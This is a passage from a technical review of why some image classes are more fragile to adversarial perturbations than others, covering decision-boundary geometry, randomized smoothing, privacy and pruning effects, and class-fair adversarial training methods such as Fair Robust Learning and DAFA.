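Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near images. Part of this flattening follows from the longer distances, because at the boundary point nearest an image, curvature around the image can't exceed 1 divided by the distance. At the median distances above, this limit is about 9 after ordinary training and 1.2 after adversarial training. Curvature away from the image has no such limit, so a reduction there would be better evidence that training flattens the boundary.

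A flatter boundary also doesn't necessarily have fewer directions in which it lies close to the input, because that depends on curvature multiplied by distance. If adversarial training halved the curvature and made the distance seven times as long, this product would be 3.5 times as large. The ratio between the distances in the tenth and first directions stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the boundary's shape relative to its distance changed much less than the distance did.

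Lei and colleagues argue the opposite, that adversarial training makes the boundary more complex, because each training example then constrains a ball around itself and more examples help determine the boundary. They found that adversarially trained networks disagreed more between training runs, but they only inferred that more examples determine the boundary. The two conclusions are compatible, since a boundary can become flatter while depending on more of the data.

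### Training method, architecture and accuracy

The training method affected boundary distances much more than the choice of network did. The ResNet-50 and the WideResNet-70-16 had similar distances after ordinary training, but the WideResNet's were longer after adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues expected this from the WideResNet's higher robust accuracy, and they attribute it more to the settings of adversarial training than to the architecture.

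This comparison supports only a narrow claim about architecture. Both networks belong to the same family, with designs from 2020 or earlier, and both classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The comparison uses one trained copy of each version, and the curvature measurements for the WideResNet cover only ten images. The networks also differ in test accuracy, but four networks are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of size and training settings. Ten images per class are also too few to compare classes reliably.

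Paiton and colleagues trained each version of the network five times on MNIST, and the results varied less between training runs than between images. They describe the results as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST images, compared with 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. With only six directions, about 90% of the mixtures led to a boundary outside the valid pixel range in the network with ordinary training. A large set of near directions may therefore be less typical of simple images, in which many pixels are fully black or white.

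### Isolated points and sharp protrusions

Paiton and colleagues regard two older explanations of adversarial examples as refuted. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples lie in rare, isolated pockets of the space around an image. Yu and colleagues attributed them in 2019 to sharp protrusions of the decision boundary.

At least on CIFAR-10, the measurements are strong evidence that the altered images that fool a network don't lie in tiny separate pockets. If they did, a search would be unlikely to find 50 directions at right angles to each other with such similar distances. But the changes that fool the network can still be a tiny share of all changes of the same length. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random change rarely points mainly along them.

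The evidence against protrusions is less complete. A narrow spike pointing at an image would bring the boundary close in one direction and leave it far away in the others, which doesn't match the slow increase in distance over 50 directions. A broad bulge towards the image is still possible, and the negative average curvature after ordinary training suggests one. The bulge could also be sharp in some of the 3,022 dimensions that the search did not reach.

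## Does the shape of the boundary explain why one class is more fragile than another?

Suppose cats are more fragile than cars. A geometric property of the boundary around cats explains this only if it differs between the two classes, it predicts their boundary distances, and changing it while keeping the training data fixed changes those distances. If the property is specific to the boundary that one network happened to learn, it could even explain why some groups are fragile in that network but not in another.

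Keeping the data fixed matters because new training data changes many things at once. In an experiment in *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), a network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane, once from all the points and once from only the easier ones. With the harder points included, the boundary bent more and the easy points were less robust. But fitting a hard point that lies close to an easy point of the other class brings the boundary closer to the easy point, whether or not the boundary bends.

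Curvature also can't determine the boundary distance by itself, because a flat boundary and a curved one can be equally far from an image. Shape can matter in another way, by putting a boundary on more sides of a class. Suppose the inputs of a class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and flat boundaries lie 3 units from its centre in several directions at right angles to each other:

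| Number of flat boundaries | Inputs classified correctly | Mean boundary distance, correctly classified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 87.4% | 0.6 |

If enough boundaries surround a class, each of its inputs is close to at least one of them. This makes the class fragile even though each boundary is flat.

### The curvature of feature clouds

Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, measured the shape of the classes rather than of the boundary. They took the features that a network's last hidden layer computes for all images of a class and treated them as a cloud of points near a curved surface. For each point in the cloud, they estimated the curvature in four steps:

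1. Find the 40 nearest points of the same class.
2. Find the directions in which these points vary. The direction with the least variation above zero serves as the perpendicular to the surface, and the others span a flat approximation to it.
3. Fit a quadratic surface, height = ½ Σ θ_ab·o_a·o_b, where o_a is a neighbour's position along direction a and the numbers θ_ab describe how the surface bends.
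4. Compute the determinant of θ. This is the Gaussian curvature, the product of the principal curvatures.

The curvature of a class is the average over all points. Ma and colleagues compared it with class accuracy in 13 networks with ordinary training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Classes with more curved clouds tended to have lower accuracy. The correlation was reliable in the last hidden layer, but not in layers one third or two thirds of the way through the network.

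The CIFAR-100 result is the most convincing because all 13 networks showed a pronounced negative correlation across 100 classes. With that many classes, a correlation of −0.20 is unlikely to be chance, whereas with ten classes it would have to reach about −0.63. But the 13 networks learned from the same images, so their results aren't independent. Ma and colleagues describe all three datasets as balanced, although SVHN has unequal class sizes.

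They then found that, as training progressed, a class's accuracy became less correlated with how well its cloud was separated from the others and more correlated with curvature. They conclude that training addresses poor separation but not curvature. In *DAFA*, by contrast, Lee, Lee and colleagues found that classes with close neighbours had lower robust accuracy at the end of training. Both results could be right, since the *DAFA* networks were trained adversarially and tested under attack.

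The curvature estimates are doubtful. In a layer with hundreds of features, a point and its 40 neighbours usually vary in 40 directions, which leaves a surface of 39 dimensions. A quadratic surface with that many dimensions has 780 coefficients, too many for 40 neighbours to determine. The printed solution also requires the inverse of a matrix that has none, because it includes identical columns for θ_ab and θ_ba. The result therefore depends on which of many surfaces that fit equally well the software returns. Ma and colleagues checked the method on two-dimensional surfaces, which have only three coefficients.

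Curvature also depends on size. Doubling every feature vector in a class leaves the shape of its cloud unchanged but halves each principal curvature, which divides the Gaussian curvature of a two-dimensional surface by four. The drop is larger in higher dimensions. A class could therefore have a low measured curvature just because its feature vectors are long or widely spread.

Even a correct estimate of curvature would be of little use for understanding the boundary. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in the feature space that Ma and colleagues studied. A cloud's curvature doesn't determine its distance from that boundary. They also compared curvature with accuracy rather than with boundary distance.

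Ma and colleagues did try to change the geometry with the images held fixed. They added a penalty to the training objective that is roughly

penalty for class i = log(G_i / G_min)

where G_i is the curvature of class i and G_min is the lowest curvature of any class. Classes with curvatures of 1, 2 and 4 would have penalties of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the network can lower the total by flattening the most curved clouds. The penalty's weight grows during training.

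With the penalty, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.1% to 71.3% on ImageNet, and accuracy varied less across classes. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 19.5% on classes with fewer than 20 training images and fell from 65.9% to 65.1% on the largest classes.

This kind of experiment could test a theory of fragility, but this one measured accuracy instead of boundary distance. It also doesn't show that flatter clouds caused the improvement, because a network can reduce the penalty by lengthening the features of the most curved classes, which raises those classes' logits. Comparing the penalty with one that only lengthens features would separate the two effects.

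### Class regions that shrink under noise

Randomized smoothing changes the boundary of a trained classifier without changing its weights or training data. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can harm some classes much more than others.

A single input number is enough to see why. Suppose a classifier assigns the values from −1 to 1 to one class and all other values to a second class. With noise of standard deviation σ, the enclosed class's share of the votes at an input x is

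Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ((−1 − x)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At the edge, x = 1, half of the noise points outward and leaves the region. Some of the noise that points inward is large enough to cross the whole region and leave on the other side. The enclosed class therefore gets less than half of the votes, 47.7% if σ = 1, and loses the edge. If the inputs of the enclosed class lie evenly between −1 and 1, the results are:

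| Noise level σ | Region of the enclosed class | Its inputs misclassified | Mean boundary distance, its correctly classified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 7% | 0.47 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 52% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | none | 100% | – |

As smoothing moves the boundary closer to inputs in the enclosed class, it moves it farther from inputs in the surrounding class. An input at 1.5 starts 0.5 from the boundary, and this distance grows to 0.57 at the second noise level and 1.02 at the third. In this example, a geometric property, enclosure, explains why smoothing makes the enclosed class more fragile than the surrounding one.

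In more dimensions, less noise is enough. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a class region inside a ball of radius R disappears if

σ > R·√(c/d)

where c is the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. The reason is that noise in d dimensions typically has length σ√d. Once this is well above R, most noisy copies land outside the ball even if they start at its centre. For two classes and a radius of 1, they calculate that the region disappears at a noise level of 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in 50. The same calculation gives about 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image.

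A region that extends to infinity can't disappear in this way, but it still shrinks if it fits inside a cone below a certain width. For CIFAR-10, the sides of the cone can be up to 83 degrees from its axis. At 90 degrees, the cone would be half of the whole space.

Mohapatra and colleagues then measured class accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same noise level to train each network and to smooth it:

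| Noise level | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean certified distance, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 |

At a noise level of 0.12, one network classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. At 1.00, it classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. The gap between the best and worst class doubled from 26 to 52 percentage points between these two levels, then narrowed to 40 at the highest level, where even the best class did badly.

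These results don't show that the region for cats is enclosed, because nobody measured its shape. The network still gets some cats right at a noise level of 1.00, which is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every possible CIFAR image lies in a ball with a radius of about 28, while the noise typically has a length of 55. A cat region inside that ball would receive almost no votes, and the network would get no cats right. So the region must extend far beyond the range of valid images, though it could still lie within a cone.

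Noise also hides detail in the image. At a noise level of 1.00, the standard deviation equals the full range from black to white. Distinguishing a cat from a dog probably takes finer detail than recognising a ship, so cats would lose more accuracy than ships whatever the shape of their decision regions.

Smoothing a network that was trained without noise changes its boundary without changing its weights. Before smoothing, the class accuracies of such a network ranged from 78% to 96%. With a noise level of 0.12, they ranged from 0% to 100%, and at 0.50 more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero. However, these results depend on boundary regions far from the images. Noise at 0.12 typically has a length of 6.7, about 60 times the median boundary distance of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured. The network may assign most very noisy images to a single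 class.

Training details also had large effects that the theory doesn't predict. At a noise level of 0.50, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 46% to 51%, but training on 50 copies lowered it to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that training with noise expands compact classes and so partly offsets the shrinking, but that with a lot of noise some compact classes can take over the others.

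A better experiment would change the noise around one class only. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) tried a related idea on points in a disc, where one class filled a very narrow sector. Smoothing with the same noise everywhere misclassified some of that class's points, and using less noise near the boundary corrected some of these errors. But they proved that in high dimensions the noise level can hardly vary if the guarantee is to hold. For a CIFAR image on which 99.9% of the noisy copies agree, the noise level at a neighbouring image has to be at least 95.3% of the level at the original.

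Enclosure also affects how well smoothing measures distance. In the example with one input number, the points 0 and 2 are both 1 unit from the original boundary. With σ = 1, the smoothed boundary is 0.93 from the first point, which is in the enclosed class, and 1.07 from the second. The standard guarantee for two classes is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It certifies only 0.48 for the first point but 1.01 for the second, because it has to hold in the worst case, a flat boundary. Smoothing therefore makes an enclosed class look more fragile than it is, which may be one reason why smoothing and attacks often gave different results in Nanda and colleagues' audit.

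### Curvature in the weights

Cuong Tran, Ferdinando Fioretto and several co-authors have studied a different kind of curvature, which describes how the loss bends as a network's weights change. They asked why changing the weights reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) studied the random noise that differentially private training adds. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied pruning, which removes the least important weights to make a network smaller.

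Let Δ be the change in the weights, g_a the gradient of group a's average loss with respect to the weights, and H_a the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small change, the increase in the group's loss is at most about

‖g_a‖·‖Δ‖ + ½·λ_a·‖Δ‖²

where λ_a is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, the top eigenvalue of H_a. If the change is random noise with standard deviation s in every weight, the gradient term averages out and the expected increase is about ½·s² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

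Small groups can have long gradients because the gradients of all examples add up to zero once training has converged. If there are only two groups, with 900 and 100 examples, the average gradient of the smaller group must be nine times as long. With more than two groups, the gradients can cancel in other ways, so the smaller group in a pair need not have the longer average gradient. In the pruning experiments on UTKFace, though, smaller ethnic groups tended to have longer gradients. Heavy pruning hardly affected accuracy on faces labelled "White", 42% of the data, but sharply lowered it on those labelled "Others", 7% of the data.

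Tran and colleagues found that group size was not a main factor in their experiments with private training. The 2022 survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* instead names the length (norm) of the inputs and their distance to the decision boundary. Long inputs tend to have long gradients, which private training shortens to a fixed limit before adding noise, so groups with long inputs lose more of their influence on what the network learns.

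The link to the decision boundary is weaker than it looks. For logistic regression with two classes, the curvature of one example's loss, summed over all directions, is

f·(1 − f)·‖x‖²

where f is the predicted probability of one class and x the input. Tran and colleagues call f·(1 − f) closeness to the boundary, because it is largest at f = 0.5. But it measures confidence, which can change without any movement of the boundary.

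Even if two groups are equally far from the boundary, noise in the weights can affect them differently when their inputs differ in length. Suppose the model gives every member of both groups a probability of 0.9 for the correct class, but one group's inputs have length 1 and the other's have length 2. All the logits are the same, and so are the distances to the boundary, but random noise in the weights raises the second group's loss four times as much. A small change in the weights w shifts the logit w·x in proportion to the length of x, while a small change in x shifts it in proportion to the length of w. A group can therefore be more sensitive to pruning or private training, which change the weights, without being more fragile to changes in its inputs.

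*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) also connects unequal harm to the model's confidence. For one family of well-behaved training problems, it proves a limit on how much fairness can be lost, and the limit is tighter when the model is confident about every group.

Both papers by Tran and co-authors include experiments that change the training objective but not the data. On a dataset of bank customers, penalising differences between groups in gradients and confidence reduced the harm from private training to both groups and narrowed the gap in harm between them. On UTKFace, requiring all ethnic groups to have the same average loss also made their gradients and average distances to the boundary more equal in the network before pruning.

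The UTKFace result is close to the evidence a geometric explanation needs, because the distances between the groups and the boundary changed while the photographs stayed the same. But the researchers changed the losses, which changed both the gradients and the distances. Raising one group's loss and lowering another's can move the boundary from one group towards the other without changing how it bends.

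### Flatter boundaries, unequal classes

Reducing the curvature of the decision boundary is not enough to make classes equally robust. If strong curvature made some classes fragile, a flatter boundary should make the classes more equal. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, and *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) likewise reports much higher curvature in ordinary networks than in robust ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But large differences between classes remain after adversarial training, such as the one between cats and cars in Xu and colleagues' network.

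Logistic regression is a clearer case, because its boundary between any two classes is exactly flat. Nanda and colleagues still found that some classes lay much farther from the boundary than others. So differences in fragility between classes don't require curvature either, although curvature could add to them in deep networks.

The position of a boundary can make one class more fragile than another even when the boundary has no shape. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of model as Xu and colleagues, with one narrow and one wide bell curve and a single threshold, which can't bend. In the earlier example, moving the threshold from its best position to the one that gives both classes the same error reduces the mean boundary distance from 1.45 to 1.09 for the narrow class and raises it from 1.91 to 2.19 for the wide one. This makes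 the classes equally accurate but widens the gap in their robustness.

Curvature could still explain why some classes are more fragile than others, because an average over a whole network can hide differences between classes. If adversarial training lowered the curvature near cats from 10 to 5 and near cars from 4 to 1, the average would fall from 7 to 3, but the curvature near cats would go from 2.5 times that near cars to five times. Both measurements of flattening are averages over each network, so they would not reveal this change. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature around only 50 images, five per class.

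The reply is fair, but it only shows that curvature could still matter. Xu and colleagues' test also could not measure how much the classes' boundary distances differed before adversarial training, so the change has no good baseline.

Paiton and colleagues report one result by class, about which other classes lie near an image. For each image, they recorded the wrong labels the network gave in the 50 directions they had found. After adversarial training, these labels were spread more evenly over the other classes for every class except birds and ships. Birds were among the more fragile classes in Xu and colleagues' network and ships among the more robust ones, so this measure doesn't correspond to fragility. It is also only a rough estimate, because it uses ten images per class.

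As of 2026, no known study shows a geometric property that differs between classes, predicts how far each class's real images lie from the boundary, and changes those distances when researchers alter it while keeping the training data fixed. The methods for such a study exist. Paiton and colleagues' search measures an image's distance to the boundary and counts the directions in which the boundary is nearly as close, a measure of how enclosed the image is. Researchers could run this search on a few hundred images per class, then retrain the network on the same images with a penalty on enclosure for one class only, much as Ma and colleagues penalised the curvature of feature clouds. To tell whether any gain in boundary distance came from the boundary's shape or its position, they would need to train from several random starts and compare the results with those from a second penalty that only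 enlarges the class's logit margins.

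## Can the differences be removed, and who bears the cost?

If a proposed cause makes a class fragile, removing that cause should help the class. But a remedy that helps doesn't show what made the class fragile, because it can work without removing the cause. For example, giving a class more weight in the training loss, a standard remedy for classes with few examples, can also help a class that is fragile for another reason.

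The earlier example with one narrow and one wide class of equal size shows why. At the threshold with the fewest errors, 0.24, the narrow class has a clean error of 10.8% and the wide one 35.2%. Suppose training counts every error on the wide class twice. The best threshold then moves to −1/3, where the narrow curve is twice as high as the wide one, and both classes have a clean error of 25.2%. Doubling the number of examples in the wide class would have had the same effect. So if reweighting works, we know that the boundary was badly placed for the class, but not why.

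### Weights and attack budgets for each class

Xu and colleagues, who measured the gap between cats and cars, also proposed a remedy in 2021, called Fair Robust Learning. It starts from an adversarially trained network and limits how far the clean error and the boundary error of any class may exceed the average, for example to 5 percentage points. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Measure both errors for every class on 300 images per class, set aside from the training data.
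2. If an error exceeds its limit, increase its weight in the loss in proportion to the excess.
3. Train the network further with the new weights.

A second version leaves the weight of the boundary error alone. Instead, it trains classes that have a high boundary error against larger attacks, of up to 16 levels per pixel value instead of 8. A third version combines the two. Xu and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent at 8 levels:

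| Training | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning, budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

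CIFAR-10 has equal class sizes, so the success of the weights there is a real case of the effect in the example, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why the worst class was weak.

Xu and colleagues argue that weights alone can't reduce boundary error properly. When they gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times its usual weight, that error fell but the clean error rose. This is likely because boundary error counts only images the network gets right, so a network can lower it by misclassifying deer near the boundary. Enlarging the training attack on deer by up to 2.5 times lowered their boundary error without raising their clean error. However, the weights reduced the worst class's overall robust error slightly more than changing the attack size did.

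Who is worse off depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the combined version lowers the worst robust error by 13.2 percentage points and the average by 3.7, but raises clean error by 1.5 points. However, Fair Robust Learning also uses the TRADES penalty on differences between predictions for clean and attacked images, which improves robustness by itself. Compared with the TRADES network in the table, the combined version lowers the worst robust error by 8.1 points and the average clean error by 2.6, but raises the average robust error by 3.4, so other classes become less robust.

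### Taking weight from close neighbours

Lee and colleagues found that a class with close neighbours tends to be less robust. Their 2024 method, DAFA, builds on this finding by shifting weight to weak classes mainly from the classes they resemble.

The network first trains for 70 epochs in the usual way. DAFA then computes p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j for attacked images of class i. In each pair of classes, the one with the lower probability for its own label counts as the harder class. Its weight rises, and the weight of the easier class falls, by

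λ × p_hard(easy) × p_easy(easy)

where λ is 1 for CIFAR-10 and all weights start at 1. Suppose that cat images get an average probability of 0.4 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.02 for "ship", while dogs get 0.5 for "dog" and ships get 0.7 for "ship". Cats then gain 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from dogs but only 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 from ships. The weight multiplies both the classification loss and the size of the training attack, so a class with a weight of 1.1 faces changes of up to 8.8 levels instead of 8.

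For the same gain, moving the boundary with a close neighbour also adds less error to the neighbouring class than moving the boundary with a distant one. In the earlier example with three equally common classes centred at −3, 0 and 2, the boundaries lie at −1.5 and 1. Moving the boundary at 1 to 1.2 lowers the middle class's error by 4.4 percentage points and raises the close neighbour's by 5.3. Getting the same gain from the other boundary would mean moving it from −1.5 to about −2, which would raise the distant class's error by 9.0 points.

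Lee and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 using A³, an attack stronger than plain projected gradient descent, and averaged the results over the last five epochs of three training runs. CFA, in the table below, is a 2023 method that adjusts the training attack for each class and averages the network's weights during training.

| Method | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class |
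|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA's average robust accuracy is only 0.75 points below that of TRADES, which is a total loss of 7.5 points over ten classes. But since the class that was worst before gained at least 9.2 points, the other nine together must have lost at least 16.7, or an average of nearly 2 points each. By the same calculation, Fair Robust Learning lowered the accuracy of the other classes by an average of at least 6 points each. DAFA takes the most from a weak class's neighbours, and in CIFAR-10 the neighbours of cats include deer, birds and dogs, which are themselves among the least robust classes.

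The comparison between the two methods supports the idea that neighbours matter, but the methods differ in more than how they distribute weight. A cleaner test would shuffle DAFA's weight transfers so that each weak class gained as much as before, but from classes chosen regardless of similarity. When Lee and colleagues used only DAFA's loss weights, the worst class's robust accuracy was 28.1%, and with only its attack budgets it was 23.6%. So most of the gain comes from the loss weights, which act like the weights for small classes.

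On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised the robust accuracy of the worst class from 1.3% to 2.3%. The dataset has 100 test images per class, so this is an improvement of one image.

### Sharper labels for hard classes

Changing the labels is another way to favour a class. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels that gave the correct class a target probability of 0.8 and divided the remaining 0.2 among the other nine classes. They then raised the target to 0.95 for hard classes and lowered it to 0.65 for easy ones. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% in the weakest class and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the second weakest, while the average went from 52.1% to 52.4%.

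To match a label exactly, the logit of the correct class must exceed each of the others by the logarithm of the ratio between their target probabilities. This margin is 5.1 for a target of 0.95, 3.6 for 0.8 and 2.8 for 0.65. Easy classes have lower targets, so training stops pushing them away from the boundary earlier than hard ones. The larger margin for hard classes resembles the one for rare classes in Lyu and colleagues' theory, although here the classes are equally common.

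*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) seems to recommend the opposite. It softened the labels of hard images, most of which are in hard classes, and this also helped those classes. The two rules may work for different reasons. Sharper labels for a whole class move the boundary in its favour, while softer labels for hard images reduce the margin that training creates around them. A combined rule could sharpen the labels of a hard class but soften those of its hardest images.

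Zhao and colleagues' full method uses distillation, in which a smaller network learns from the output probabilities of a larger one that is already robust. Each class has its own temperature, which sharpens or smooths these probabilities. After every epoch, the method lowers the temperature of classes whose loss under attack is above average and raises it for the others. The proper baseline is RSLAD, an earlier distillation method without separate temperatures. All results in this table are robust accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

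| Method | Projected gradient descent, average | Projected gradient descent, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.8% | 30.4% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 49.1% | 31.7% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| DAFA | 51.9% | 35.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| RSLAD | 54.0% | 28.5% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Separate temperatures | 54.5% | 36.5% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

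With separate temperatures, the worst class gains 8 points against projected gradient descent, and the average rises slightly. Against the stronger AutoAttack, the worst class gains 5.5 points, but the average falls by 1. The other nine classes must then have lost at least 1.7 points each on average, a loss that the results from the weaker attack did not show.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved stage of training that researchers test, also matters. For every method, Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. DAFA improves on TRADES in the worst class by 3.1 points in their comparison and by 9.2 points in Lee and colleagues' own tests. Much of the difference comes from TRADES, whose worst-class accuracy is 25.9% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison and 21.3% in Lee and colleagues' tests. The two teams also used different attacks,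 but stopping ordinary training at a better moment may provide part of the apparent benefit of a fairness method.

### Unequal class sizes on purpose

Giving hard classes more images tests the role of data more directly. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, did this with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured an image's hardness by its average logit margin over training, and a class's hardness by the average over its images. They then removed the easiest images from easy classes and added images to hard ones.

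Adding copies or blends of existing images made little or no difference. Adding images generated by a diffusion model helped more, especially when the researchers picked the hardest ones. With these, the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes fell from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Pukowski and Osmani put the same reductions at only about 0.5 and 1 point, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

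Real images worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly removed between 33% and 75% of the images in each class, then added some of them back to the hard classes. This reduced the gap by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100.

Copying an image has the same effect on the training objective as doubling its weight, yet copies failed here while class weights worked in Fair Robust Learning and DAFA. This is probably because an ordinary network fits nearly all of its training images, after which their loss is close to zero and multiplying it changes little. An adversarially trained network usually can't fit every attacked image, so the weights keep influencing which errors it makes. New images, unlike copies or weights, add information about the class. The result suggests that hard classes need more data than easy ones to reach the same accuracy.

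Overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, but easy classes lost some accuracy. The network also wrongly assigned more images to the hard classes, and precision (the share of a class's predictions that are correct) varied more between classes. Pukowski and Osmani consider this trade-off unavoidable because classes with high accuracy also tend to have high precision, but that correlation doesn't prove it. If new images helped a network mistake fewer cats for dogs and fewer dogs for cats, both accuracy and precision would rise for cats. The study used no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the hard classes moved farther from the boundary.

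### The price of equal accuracy

The remedies from adversarial training are meant to reduce differences in robust error, and usually in clean error too. Many fairness methods equalise only clean error. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran and colleagues argue that doing so can make a classifier less robust.

Their model is the one with a narrow and a wide bell curve. The clean errors are equal when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both centres. With centres at −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, that means

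(t + 1) / 1 = (1 − t) / 2

so t = −1/3. For two centres a distance D apart, with the wide curve K times as wide as the narrow one, the threshold lies D/(K + 1) from the narrow class's centre. The results for attacks that shift values by up to 0.25 are:

| | Threshold with the fewest clean errors (0.24) | Threshold with equal clean errors (−1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, average | 23.0% | 25.2% |
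| Robust error, narrow class | 16.2% | 33.8% |
| Robust error, wide class | 39.9% | 29.4% |
| Robust error, average | 28.0% | 31.6% |

The harm falls on the narrow class, whose robust error more than doubles. Roughly two thirds of the rise in average robust error comes from additional clean errors, and the rest from correctly classified inputs that now lie within 0.25 of the boundary. Adversarial training would have moved the threshold the other way, to 0.44, because that lowers the average robust error. Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness and robustness move the boundary in opposite directions.

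They also prove that, of all thresholds between the two centres, the one with equal errors has the smallest average distance from the inputs. A simpler argument gives the same result. If two equally common classes have the same error rate, the same number of inputs from each class fall on the wrong side, so half of all inputs lie on each side of the threshold. The threshold is therefore the median, which is the point with the smallest average distance to a set of numbers. This argument requires equal class sizes but not the bell curves.

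The theorem is weaker evidence of fragility than the increase in robust error, because its average includes misclassified inputs, which gain no protection from being far from the boundary. In the example, the average distance over all inputs falls from 1.53 to 1.45 when the threshold moves to −1/3. Over only the correctly classified inputs, it is 1.64 at both thresholds, because the narrow class becomes more fragile and the wide class less so, and the two changes cancel out.

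Tran and colleagues then looked for the effect in deep networks. They mainly used UTKFace, where one task was to predict a person's ethnic label from five options and the other was to predict their age bracket from nine. During training they added a penalty for differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. As they strengthened this penalty, the accuracy gaps between groups narrowed, the average clean error rose, and the average distance to the boundary fell sharply. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

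Tran and colleagues estimated distances to the decision boundary from the gap between the two highest softmax outputs. These estimates are doubtful, because a penalty on the loss can shrink that gap without moving the boundary. Their attack results are more convincing. For the ethnicity task, networks trained with the penalty had boundary errors up to 9% higher than a network trained without it. The attack took only one random step and one step along the gradient, so a stronger attack might give a different figure. The groups in this task are also the classes that the network predicts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer equalises accuracy between groups that the network doesn't predict, for example between men and women in a network that predicts age.

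Part of the conflict between equal accuracy and robustness may come from the loss function. The usual loss keeps growing as an input gets farther onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme inputs can pull the boundary towards another class. Tran and colleagues replaced it with the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1. In their tests, this weakened the conflict but did not remove it.

### Equal distances and equal accuracy

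Nanda and colleagues seem to disagree. They write that reducing robustness bias need not come at the expense of other kinds of fairness. They support this with the drawing of two boundaries that both separate the classes without error. One of these boundaries leaves the round points and the crosses equally exposed, and choosing it doesn't reduce accuracy for anyone.

The two papers equalise different quantities. Tran and colleagues make clean errors equal and find that robustness suffers. Nanda and colleagues want correctly classified inputs of every group to be equally far from the boundary, and claim only that accuracy need not suffer. In the example with the bell curves, each kind of equality requires a different threshold:

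| What is the same for both classes | Threshold | Clean error, narrow / wide | Average robust error, shifts up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | −0.33 | 25.2% / 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Robust error | −0.25 | 22.7% / 26.6% | 30.9% |
| Share of correct inputs more than 0.25 from the boundary | 0.13 | 13.0% / 33.1% | 28.4% |
| Mean boundary distance of correct inputs | 0.63 | 5.2% / 42.6% | 28.0% |

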